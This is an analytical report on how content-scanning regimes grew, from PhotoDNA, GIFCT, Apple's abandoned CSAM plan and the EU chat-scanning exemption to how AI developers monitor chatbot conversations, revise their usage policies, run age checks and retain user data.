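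The terms of Microsoft's donation were probably the weakest limit on the spread of scanning. Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to NCMEC to help online services fight child exploitation, but by 2021 GIFCT's terrorism database supported it too. Microsoft owned the program and had co-founded the database, so it was free to allow another use. Even a strict licence would have made little difference, because GIFCT mainly used PDQ, a similar program that Facebook had released for anyone to use.

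Who controls the list of hashes matters more. NCMEC creates the set used with PhotoDNA, so a company that relies on it cannot add a new category. At the IWF, human assessors view and grade every image, and a separate team checks their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. GIFCT's members, by contrast, decide for themselves which hashes to contribute within the shared rules. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2 percent of the hashes, although most of that feedback agreed with the labels. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. This protects privacy, but it also means outsiders cannot check a list by looking at its hashes and have to trust whoever compiles it.

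The legal definition makes that trust easier to justify. According to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, the IWF assesses every image against the threshold for criminal content. If someone asked it to add pictures of weapons, its staff could reply that these are not child abuse images. GIFCT had no comparable definition of terrorism. The UN list gave it a clear boundary for a while but excluded the Christchurch video, which almost everyone involved wanted to stop.

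Companies copied the method used to scan for child abuse images and started another list for terrorist content, leaving the abuse-image lists as they were. A controlled list and a clear definition can keep one system narrow, but they cannot prevent a company from using the same method with a new list.

### Which conditions also hold for AI conversations

Arnold's reasoning about existing technology applies even more strongly to AI developers than it did to BT. BT needed the websites' addresses to extend Cleanfeed, whereas a developer whose monitoring model reads written policies needs only a new policy. A developer that already scans conversations for weapons requests would struggle to convince a court or a minister that scanning for something else was technically impossible. A claimant would still need a legal basis for such an order, as the film studios had in section 97A.

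Violent attacks can also create pressure to change the rules, as Christchurch did for GIFCT and Tumbler Ridge did for OpenAI. Concerns about fairness could also lead developers to monitor more. If a developer monitors support for only some violent movements, critics can reasonably call the policy biased, and adding the missing movements is easier to defend than removing those already covered.

The IWF's assessors have seen the images on their list, and the studios could name the websites they wanted blocked. An AI developer has no such list for typed requests and must rely on a definition. AI developers therefore routinely face the difficulty that GIFCT described with bomb-making instructions, because a novelist, a mining engineer and a would-be bomber may ask a chatbot similar questions.

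AI developers also face fewer procedural obstacles, because a developer can change its own monitoring rules without consulting competitors, a judge or its users. Before the 2021 expansion, GIFCT interviewed all its members and commissioned outside research. Film studios had to apply to a court for orders, at a cost of about £14,000 per website even when nobody opposed them. In the Cartier case, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, made submissions on behalf of third parties the orders might affect.

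However, such a change applies only to that developer's products, whereas a new GIFCT category becomes available to every company using the database. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT did not list it among the members that had connected or were connecting to the database. Most of those members use the database to check content that people upload or share.

The cost of human review may limit how far AI developers expand their monitoring. Internet providers did not face this limit because web blocking runs automatically. BT needed only five employees to support Cleanfeed, apparently alongside other duties. Each new category of AI monitoring gives reviewers more to read, unless models take over more of the checking.

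The consequences for users also differ. A customer who tried to open one of the blocked counterfeit shops would learn why the page did not load, and the order did not require the provider to report the customer to anyone. An AI developer may read a flagged conversation without telling the user, and may refer a serious case to the police.

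## What happened when Apple and the EU proposed to scan private messages?

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos for child abuse images, and sixteen months later it dropped the plan. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search private messages, including encrypted ones. As of early December 2026 the EU had not passed that law, though a temporary one lets companies scan unencrypted messages if they choose. Both plans began with the same purpose as PhotoDNA, and their opponents doubted that anything would limit the scanning to that purpose.

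### Apple's design

Apple planned to do the matching on the phone, whereas most companies that scan photos do it on their own servers. According to Apple's FAQ, *Expanded Protections for Children*, the system would check only photos that the user chose to upload to iCloud Photos, and only for known CSAM.

*Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) explains that a program called NeuralHash would compute a fingerprint from a photo's key features. The phone would compare this with a list of fingerprints, scrambled so that nobody could read them, and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" when uploading the photo. Apple could not open any voucher until an account had more than a set number of matches. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, Apple would then run a second, independent fingerprint check on small copies of the matching photos before its staff looked at them.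 If the staff confirmed the matches, Apple would report the user to NCMEC.

Apple put the chance of a false positive at one in a trillion. The threshold makes such a low figure possible. As an invented example, suppose the program wrongly matches one photo in a million and a user stores 10,000 photos. The chance of at least one false match is about 1 percent, far too high for a system used by hundreds of millions of people, but the chance of five or more is about one in a trillion. This assumes that the errors are unrelated, which they might not be if the user stores twenty near-identical shots of the same scene.

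Apple also tried to prevent any one government from adding pictures to the list. It would accept a fingerprint only if child safety groups in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, according to Robertson's *Apple says its iCloud scanning will rely on multiple child safety groups*. Apple promised to refuse if a government demanded that it add other images. "We will not accede to any government's request to expand it," it wrote in an answer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021).

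### The objection that only policy held the limit

Critics imagined a government giving Apple a different list of images to detect. 9to5Mac (2021) gave the example of a photograph censored in China, which shows a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square. Under Apple's design, a second jurisdiction would have to supply the same picture, and Apple's reviewers would see that it did not show child abuse. But both safeguards relied on Apple continuing to run the system as it had described. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that even a "narrowly scoped backdoor is still a backdoor", as Silicon Republic reported.

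That October, prominent cryptographers and security researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that client-side scanning, which searches people's own devices, creates serious risks for everyone, while its help to the police is "at best problematic" (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They warned that it can fail, that people can evade it and that those in control can abuse it. They also argued that running the scan on the device is not a security feature, although proponents had presented it as a protection because little or no information leaves the phone unless the program finds something.

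Critics mainly objected that policy, not technology, would limit the search to abuse images. Hash matching works with any list of images. Apple's plan to scan only photos bound for iCloud was also a choice, and Educated Guesswork pointed out that nothing in the system prevented Apple from scanning photos that never left the phone. Once such a system exists, a government that wants to search everyone's photos only has to get the list or the settings changed, instead of having to get somebody to build and install the tool.

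The objection does not show that Apple would have widened the search, and NCMEC's own lists have stayed limited to CSAM. However, a promise to refuse is weak protection against a court or a legislature. A judge ordered BT to extend Cleanfeed even though BT had talked of cancelling it instead.

### Why Apple withdrew

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021, saying it wanted to gather comments and improve the design. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). That same week it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which lets only the user's own devices read them. Educated Guesswork had suggested in 2021 that the scanning might be preparation for such encryption, since Apple would need a way to deal with abuse images it could no longer see, but Apple introduced the encryption without the scanning.

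Apple gave fuller reasons for dropping the plan in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, asked it to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to steal it. He added that searching for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create a desire to search encrypted messages for other types. Two years earlier, Apple had dismissed much the same argument by promising to refuse any demand to expand the scanning to other content.

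Apple kept a revised version of another tool from the same announcement, which checks for sexually explicit images in messages that children send or receive and warns the child. In the first design, the phone would notify the parents if a child of 12 or under viewed or sent the image anyway, but Apple said it would never share these messages with the police. This tool also examined private content on the phone, and arguably more of it, since it had to classify new pictures rather than compare them with a list. Its results stayed within the family, which probably made it easier to accept.

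### The EU's temporary exemption

In Europe the dispute began with a change in telecommunications law that extended EU confidentiality rules to webmail and internet messaging on 21 December 2020. Some companies were already scanning these services for child abuse and now needed an exemption to continue. The EU adopted one in July 2021, to last until it could agree on a permanent law. It allowed companies to scan voluntarily for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, which is an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes.

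The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but that February the negotiators agreed to extend it to 3 April 2026, Agence Europe reported. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years. The member states agreed, but Parliament wanted to narrow the exemption and renew it only until August 2027. Under Parliament's version, companies could search for new images or grooming only after a specific report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*.

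Talks on the extension collapsed on 16 March 2026, and ten days later the European Parliament rejected it by 311 votes to 228. Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against the scanning, wrote that Parliament had voted earlier that day, by a single vote, against the automated assessment of unknown material. The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

The exemption returned in July. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes how Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a political manoeuvre to get it through. According to *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026), Parliament amended the two articles that define its scope on 9 July, and the member states adopted it two weeks later. The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028, by which time a measure introduced as temporary will have been in force for most of seven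 years, with a gap of less than four months.

### What the exemption permits

The new exemption, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), limits the purpose, content and methods of scanning. Companies may scan only to detect, report and remove online child sexual abuse. They may not scan audio or any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", which excludes messages on WhatsApp and Signal. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. To detect grooming, it must rely on objective risk factors such as a difference in age.

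A person must confirm a suspected new image or grooming conversation before the company reports it. The company may store data about a suspected case for no more than 12 months, and only for listed purposes, such as reporting the case or handling a complaint. It must consult a data protection authority about its technology, tell users clearly that it is relying on the exemption, and publish yearly figures on cases, complaints and errors. Companies already using a technology have a few extra months to complete the consultation.

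Five companies currently carry out this voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026): Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo.

### From voluntary scanning to the proposed law

The Commission proposed the permanent law in 2022. It is officially a regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse, but is widely known as Chat Control. Under the voluntary exemption, scanning had already expanded from known images to new images and grooming. The proposal would have made this scanning compulsory for services that received an order, and would have included end-to-end encrypted messages. Since a company cannot read such messages as they pass through its servers, it would have had to search them on the user's device, as Apple had planned to do with photos.

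Parliament rejected that approach in 2023 and would accept detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The member states did not agree on a position until 26 November 2025, when they dropped the obligation to scan and kept voluntary scanning. Critics quoted by Tsai replied that the draft would still put pressure on services to volunteer, because it rewarded or penalised them depending on whether they did.

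Negotiators then had to decide whether services could choose to scan everyone or would be required to scan suspects, as *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) summarised it. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, still produced no agreement on private chats. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council, which represents the member states, noted afterwards that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

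A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November recorded the remaining differences, and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes them.

| Position | Whose messages | What companies could search for |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary exemption now in force | Any user's unencrypted messages | Known images, new images and grooming |
| At least nine member states | Any user's unencrypted messages | Known images, new images and grooming |
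| Several other member states | Any user's unencrypted messages | Known and new images |
| Some member states | Any user's unencrypted messages | Known images |
| Parliament | Those of specific users, with approval in advance | Known images |

The cable also showed that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, was considering approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups because it found the negotiators too inflexible. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders.

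According to Reuter, a further leak on 1 December showed that Ireland had proposed changing the rules on voluntary scanning by deleting the sentence that explicitly protected encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to search messages on users' devices before encryption, a method Parliament had rejected three years earlier. The deletion would remove the clearest legal barrier to that method, although it would not require anyone to scan messages.

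As of 5 December 2026, there was no permanent law. The member states' ambassadors had met on 2 December, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will remain in force until April 2028.

### The case for scanning

Child protection groups argue that scanning already works. The IWF describes matching known images as effective, widely used and respectful of privacy. In early December it told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU reached agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). According to the EU's text, voluntary scanning has helped to identify and rescue victims.

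Police make a similar argument. On the day Parliament rejected the extension, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about losing material for investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Her warning was a forecast, and Europol relies on the reports, but it is also well placed to know how investigations begin.

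The argument for scanning for more than known images is that a new image or a grooming conversation may lead to a child who is still in danger, while known images record past abuse. A coalition of children's rights groups has asked for a permanent legal basis that includes grooming, and France and Hungary told the other member states that they would not give it up. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The videos are strong evidence that services miss a great deal, but weaker evidence for searching private messages, unless they were circulating there. The Commission said that some companies do not scan at scale across the EU because they are unsure whether the law allows it.

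### The case against it

Opponents object to searching people whom nobody suspects. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, said mass surveillance is incompatible with the rule of law even when companies carry it out voluntarily. He would require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and a search limited to particular suspects and known material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, believes the courts would strike down any law permitting mass surveillance. The temporary exemption itself acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including those whose messages contain nothing illegal.

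On the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists made a broader appeal for the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Confidentiality also matters to the children the law is meant to protect. According to the exemption's recitals, which explain its purpose, victims need secure ways to talk to a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer.

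The accuracy of scanning is harder to judge than either side suggests. Apple's figure of one in a trillion was its own estimate for a system it never launched, and it depended on finding several copies of known images in one account. Software that looks for grooming has no list to compare messages with, and a single conversation may be enough to trigger a report. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, pointed out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning gave no clear answer on whether the scanning was proportionate.

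The new exemption requires companies to report the number and proportion of false positives for each technology. Their first reports are due six months after the exemption took effect, around early 2027, which is later than negotiators hoped to finish the permanent law. The Commission's evaluation is due a year after those reports, a couple of months before the exemption expires. Legislators may therefore have to decide whether to make the scanning permanent before they see the evidence they asked for.

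### Which limits apply to AI developers

Encryption was the firmest limit on the EU's plan. To search encrypted messages, a company would have to change the software on hundreds of millions of phones, and opponents could notice and contest that change before the search began. An AI developer does not face this obstacle, because its model has to read a user's message to answer it. The text is already on servers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can add another classifier without changing anything on the user's device. For AI services, the nearest equivalent to encryption is the customer-controlled storage designed for businesses.

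Because the European exemption had an expiry date, supporters had to win a new vote to keep it, and in March 2026 they lost. But the lapse let them argue that children were at risk until the exemption was restored, and it was back within four months. AI developers' usage policies normally have no expiry date, so a new category of monitoring continues until the company decides to remove it.

Votes mattered because no single EU institution could widen the scanning alone. Parliament was unable to impose targeted searches, as were the member states to make broad ones permanent. The resulting deadlock lasted more than four years and kept the compulsory scheme from taking effect. An AI developer can change its own monitoring without any such agreement. The EU's exemption does not impose this requirement, since it concerns services that carry messages between people, and a chatbot conversation involves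 only one person.

The EU also allows text scanning only by software that can detect suspicious patterns but cannot understand the substance of a conversation. Current AI monitoring would have difficulty meeting this condition, since OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, for example, depends on understanding that substance.

Of the limits on Apple's plan, only public opposition also applies to AI developers. No law had forced Apple to withdraw. Opposition worked partly because Apple described the design, including the list, the threshold and the review, before launching it, so critics could object to specific features while the company could still easily withdraw. OpenAI, by contrast, was already using its looser referral criteria when the public learned of them. Opposition can also fade. The German government ruled out scanning without suspicion in 2025, but campaigners say its interior ministry was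 supporting the voluntary version in Brussels a year later.

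## What has been added to the monitoring since it began?

OpenAI introduced monitoring as a way to relax its rules. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring businesses to register the applications they built on its models. It said it would instead look for violations by automated and manual methods, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). The monitoring began as a check on what developers built, but OpenAI now also uses it to notice teenagers in distress, and has announced that it will end conversations that dwell on violence.

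### How the usage policies changed

Monitoring can enforce only the rules in a usage policy, but the policy does not show which of those rules a classifier checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their policies several times, adding some rules and loosening others.

| Version | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2022 | Automated and manual monitoring | Registration of applications |
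| Anthropic, June 2024, compared with September 2023 | Attacks on critical infrastructure, false election information, disordered eating, evading a ban, jailbreaks, giving access to people in unsupported places | Ban on sports betting; bans on automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing, which became rules requiring human review and disclosure |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Section on compromising computers and networks | Blanket ban on campaigning and lobbying; human review and disclosure for dealings between businesses |
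| OpenAI, October 2025 | One set of rules for all products; express ban on tailored legal or medical advice without a professional | None in the changelog |
| Anthropic, November 2026, compared with June 2024 | Hidden sponsorship, planting misleading sources for AI systems to cite, software for weapons, resale of access, cruelty to models | Ban on depicting graphic violence, which now covers only promoting, trivialising or glorifying it |
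| OpenAI, November 2026 | Detailed ban on supplying training material for rival models; human review of high-stakes actions as well as decisions; prior approval for platforms that pass on access to its models | Ban on unlicensed advice, which now covers only tools offered to others |

Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on political content because users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 it still prohibited deceptive uses and voter targeting. The section on democratic processes in its current policy no longer lists voter targeting, although the clauses on tracking and profiling may still cover some of it. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying, so a volunteer who asks for help with an election leaflet probably breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

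Other changes help users who might be flagged by mistake. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited content that depicted graphic violence or support for extremist groups, which on a strict reading included many thrillers. It now prohibits glorifying such violence and giving extremists material support. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes OpenAI's October 2025 ban on unlicensed advice, which could have applied to someone asking about their own tenancy. The November 2026 version instead applies to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others.

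Anthropic has also changed when it may punish a user. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) said the company might act if it "discovered" a violation. In 2024 Anthropic changed this to "learn", and it now says it may act if it suspects that a user may have broken the rules. The change doesn't prohibit any new uses, but it exposes more people to sanctions. The new wording may be more accurate, since a classifier produces a score rather than proof. The current policy also restores warnings, which Anthropic listed in 2023 and left out in 2024, so a suspicion need not lead to a ban.

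Anthropic did not mention monitoring in its 2023 policy. It added a sentence about detection and monitoring in 2024, but the practice was probably older, because Anthropic uses the policy's former name on an early page about its enforcement team.

Both companies often describe their revisions as clarifications. OpenAI's changelog gives clearer wording as a reason for the revisions of January 2024, January 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* likewise mentions "protection and clarity". Some of these clarifications extend a rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The company now prohibits automating high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions. Filing a benefits claim without asking anyone is certainly an action by an AI agent, though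 arguably not a decision. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this change as clarifying the requirements.

Outside summaries can make the opposite mistake and present an old rule as new. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, says in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* that Anthropic's policy of 12 November 2026 "now explicitly prohibits weapons development". But Anthropic had prohibited designing weapons since at least 2023, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a detailed weapons clause from before the rewrite. The rewrite added narrower bans on testing weapons, writing software for targeting or fire control, and mounting weapons on drones.

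### Additions beyond weapons and abuse

Some of the newer rules and measures protect the user being monitored, and others mainly protect the developer's business.

| Addition | Date | Stated reason | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against self-harm | In Anthropic's policy by September 2023 | OpenAI, for its similar rules: to avoid facilitating harm and guide people to support | The user |
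| Notices to parents | Autumn 2025, extended July 2026 | To support the teenager's safety | The user |
| Trusted contact for adults | Announced April 2026 | The user may need more support | The user |
| Continuous age prediction | October 2026 | To give under-18s a suitable version of ChatGPT | Teenage users |
| Ending chats that fixate on violence | Announced October 2026 | To recognise and respond to a risk of violence | The public |
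| Rules on covert influence | In Anthropic's policy by September 2023, since extended | To stop misleading or invasive activity | The public |
| Rules on unsupported regions | In Anthropic's policy by June 2024 | None in the policy | The company |
| Rules on copying a model's abilities | In Anthropic's policy by September 2023, set out in detail by OpenAI in November 2026 | OpenAI: a copy may lack the original's safeguards | The company, and the public if the copy is dangerous |
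| Identity checks on some Claude accounts | April 2026 | To prevent abuse, enforce the policy and comply with the law | The company and the public |

Anthropic's policy also prohibits sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, which the 2023 and 2024 versions did not. The rule protects none of the three groups, unless one counts users who might get into the habit of cruelty. Whether it fits the policy's stated purpose of preventing real-world harm depends on whether a model can be harmed, which is disputed.

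### Distress, age and parents

Unlike rules on weapons, rules on self-harm are often broken by the person they are meant to protect. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited encouraging or engaging in self-harm, and it now also prohibits asking for methods or for ways to hide self-harm from others. A suicidal user who asks such a question has broken the policy, but closing the account would do little to help. OpenAI says ChatGPT responds to such users by showing local crisis services and encouraging them to contact a professional or someone they trust. The notices to parents and the trusted contact feature go further, because OpenAI itself alerts another person.

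OpenAI has widened the grounds for alerting parents in small steps. The alerts it introduced in autumn 2025 covered possible acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). It is now working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

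Each step resembles the one before, but the original notice was for a teenager who might be in danger, and the planned one is for a subject the teenager keeps raising. Parents cannot read the conversations, but they would learn the subject from an alert that gives violence as the reason for a pause.

To apply special rules to teenagers, OpenAI uses an age prediction system that estimates from signals such as behaviour whether a user is under 18. In October 2026 OpenAI said the system now keeps checking new signals and may move a user into the teen version at any time. The system has to assess adults too to find teenagers. If it misjudged 1 percent of 500 million adults (both numbers are invented), five million people would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

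The same announcement made such a mistake more serious, because ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. An adult locksmith whom the system misclassifies as a 16-year-old would lose useful answers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had promised regular safety reports but had not committed to including the error rates of its age predictions.

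### Ending conversations that fixate on violence

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end a chat that showed signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. The safeguards were due to start rolling out within weeks.

This extends enforcement to behaviour that may fall short of misuse. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits threats, terrorism and violence, but not a preoccupation with violence. A horror writer, a war reporter or the victim of an assault might return to the subject for weeks without planning to hurt anyone. But OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect others. It can therefore pause such an account without amending its list of prohibited uses, and comparing versions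 of the list would not reveal the change.

The measure may still be justified. Someone working up to an attack may not state a plan, and ending the chat is much less intrusive than contacting the police. It also gives OpenAI a response between doing nothing and closing the account. Its fairness depends largely on how often the system misclassifies an interest in violence as a fixation on it. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends, and even that number would not show how many it ended by mistake.

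Another part of the announcement does not require monitoring individuals. ChatGPT will give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, such as how an attacker obtained weapons. Historians and journalists will lose some useful answers, but OpenAI does not need to judge what kind of person is asking.

### Covert influence campaigns

Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited disinformation campaigns and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which people use fake or secretly linked accounts to mislead others about who is speaking. The current policy has a section on such deception that extends well beyond politics. It covers fake reviews, networks of supposedly independent websites, and messages that hide who paid for them. It also prohibits planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to use. That rule protects Anthropic's product as well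 as the public, because Claude can use web searches to answer questions.

This expansion came after Anthropic had allowed ordinary campaigning, so the policy now restricts deception more and political content less. That makes sense in principle but is harder to enforce. A classifier can recognise a campaign speech from its text, but it can't detect that way whether a company secretly paid for an opinion article. To find out, Anthropic has to look at who holds the account, what else they have written and where the article appears, so a narrower ban can require broader monitoring.

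### Rules that protect the developer

Two of Anthropic's rules concern who uses Claude and what they do with its answers, so a user can break them even if every conversation is harmless. In June 2024 the company prohibited giving account access to people in unsupported locations, and it now also prohibits people in those locations from using Claude. Someone there who asks only for a soup recipe still breaks the policy, and only information about the account, such as its location, could reveal the violation.

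The other rule prohibits distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A competitor can send a model many thousands of questions and train its own model to imitate the replies, at far less cost than developing the same abilities itself. Anthropic has prohibited this since at least September 2023, so the rule is not a later addition. The company now allows exceptions with its permission.

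In November 2026, OpenAI expanded on its own restrictions by listing the tasks they cover, including writing training exercises, scoring another model's answers and filtering data. A contractor who prepares such material for a rival breaks the rules even without training a model. Research, benchmarking and ordinary software development remain allowed.

OpenAI's safety argument for the rule is that a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real risk, but the rule covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. Someone who used ChatGPT's answers to train a dangerous model that did not compete with OpenAI would not break it. The rule's limits match OpenAI's commercial interest better than its safety argument. OpenAI could reply that the most capable copies are likely to be substitutes, and that a broader ban would stop much useful research.

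OpenAI has also brought back part of the system that monitoring replaced. Since 20 November 2026, platforms that give other people direct access to its models have needed its prior approval, though applications that only use a model to power their features have not. For some of the risks of resold access, approval may be less intrusive than monitoring, because it requires a platform to explain itself before it starts rather than examining what its users write afterwards.

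### Two changes reported in June 2026

When OpenAI revised its privacy policy on 12 June 2026, it seems to have moved an existing disclosure to a more prominent place rather than added a new power. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026) classed the revision as negative for users and told consumers that the company "monitors all messages and content you submit" to detect fraud and prohibited uses. But ConductAtlas also wrote that the authorisation had previously appeared in separate documentation, and OpenAI had announced its monitoring as early as November 2022. ConductAtlas paraphrases the clause, so the policy's actual wording may be less sweeping than "all messages".

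Users would have found the change hard to notice among the others. The same revision also covered advertising and finding a user's contacts on OpenAI's services. ConductAtlas counted 11 material changes to the policy in 94 days.

The other report concerned identity checks for Claude users. Anthropic began asking some people for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026 and formalized the checks in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of the company's help page and shows that the checks predate the June version, since the April version already asked for a physical ID and warned that a selfie might be necessary.

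Reports also differed on who would face a check. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* said that Anthropic would ask for identification when it suspected abuse or an underage user. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quoted an earlier, broader explanation from Anthropic, which said that users might need ID for "certain capabilities" and as part of "routine platform integrity checks". A routine check does not require a flag, so a user who is asked for ID may not be under suspicion.

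Persona, which also confirms ages for OpenAI, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example during an appeal, but does not copy the images. It also describes contractual limits on Persona's use of the data. Another version, Anthropic's *Identity verification*, describes limits on its "fraud prevention partners". The permitted purposes are almost the same in both, but the plural "partners" leaves room for more companies to handle the data.

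Identity checks add to the monitoring by letting Anthropic connect conversations to a named person with a passport. Without a check, it might know an account only by an email address and a payment card. The checks make it harder for someone to return after a ban, which is a legitimate aim, but they also make any later use of the conversations more serious for the user.

### What developers disclose about violent content

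Policies are easier to compare than the decisions staff make under them. *AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta describe their handling of violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Aaronson and Moreno examined what the companies say on their websites, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. A related entry in a research archive has the subtitle "The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content", which suggests a critical verdict.

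The three companies do not have the same control over their models. Anthropic runs Claude itself or through cloud providers, but Meta has released Llama models that others can run on their own computers, where Meta cannot see the conversations. A published promise to monitor violent content would have little effect on those copies.

Brinsa, who runs a consultancy and writes about chatbot failures, complains that Anthropic's policies specify what the company may do about a violent conversation, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that staff read and do not report.

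Anthropic's usage policy largely supports the complaint. In it, the company commits that it "will report" child abuse material and cases where a child may be at imminent risk. The section on violence lists what users must not do but contains no such commitment. Anthropic's access rules for its covered models govern who may open a stored conversation, but they do not specify which violent remarks would lead a reviewer to act.

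## How long are conversations kept, and who can opt out?

How long a developer keeps conversations limits how far back a widened search can reach. People with personal accounts can shorten that period but can't opt out of storage entirely. Only approved business customers can arrange for a developer to store none of their text. Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models in June 2026 and partly restored it three months later.

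### Current retention periods

How long a developer keeps a conversation depends mainly on whether the user has deleted it and whether monitoring has flagged it. The period also differs between the developer's own apps and its API, which other companies' software uses to send text to a model.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Deleted or unsaved conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
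|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, personal and business | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
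| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 72 hours if the user has turned saving off | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot with Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's rules | Anthropic's rules | Anthropic's rules |

Anthropic publishes its retention periods in *How long do you store my data?* for personal plans and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. The longest periods apply to flagged conversations. In a hypothetical case where the API handles a million conversations a day and classifiers flag 1 percent, Anthropic would at any time hold the text of about 30 million ordinary conversations and 7.3 million flagged ones, along with 26 million classifier scores. When the offence is rare, most flags are mistaken, so much of the flagged text kept for two years could come from innocent people. Anthropic does not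 say that it deletes the text sooner if a reviewer dismisses the flag.

ChatGPT users can delete a chat, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception for chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. For safety reasons, OpenAI may also store temporary chats for as long as 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

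Gemini keeps conversations for 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini*, an overview of the app's settings. Deleting a chat does not remove it if a human reviewer has already read it, because Google stores those chats separately from the user's account (Google, 2025). Terms.Law (2026), which publishes automated assessments of companies' terms, found that the three-year and 72-hour periods were still in force in June 2026.

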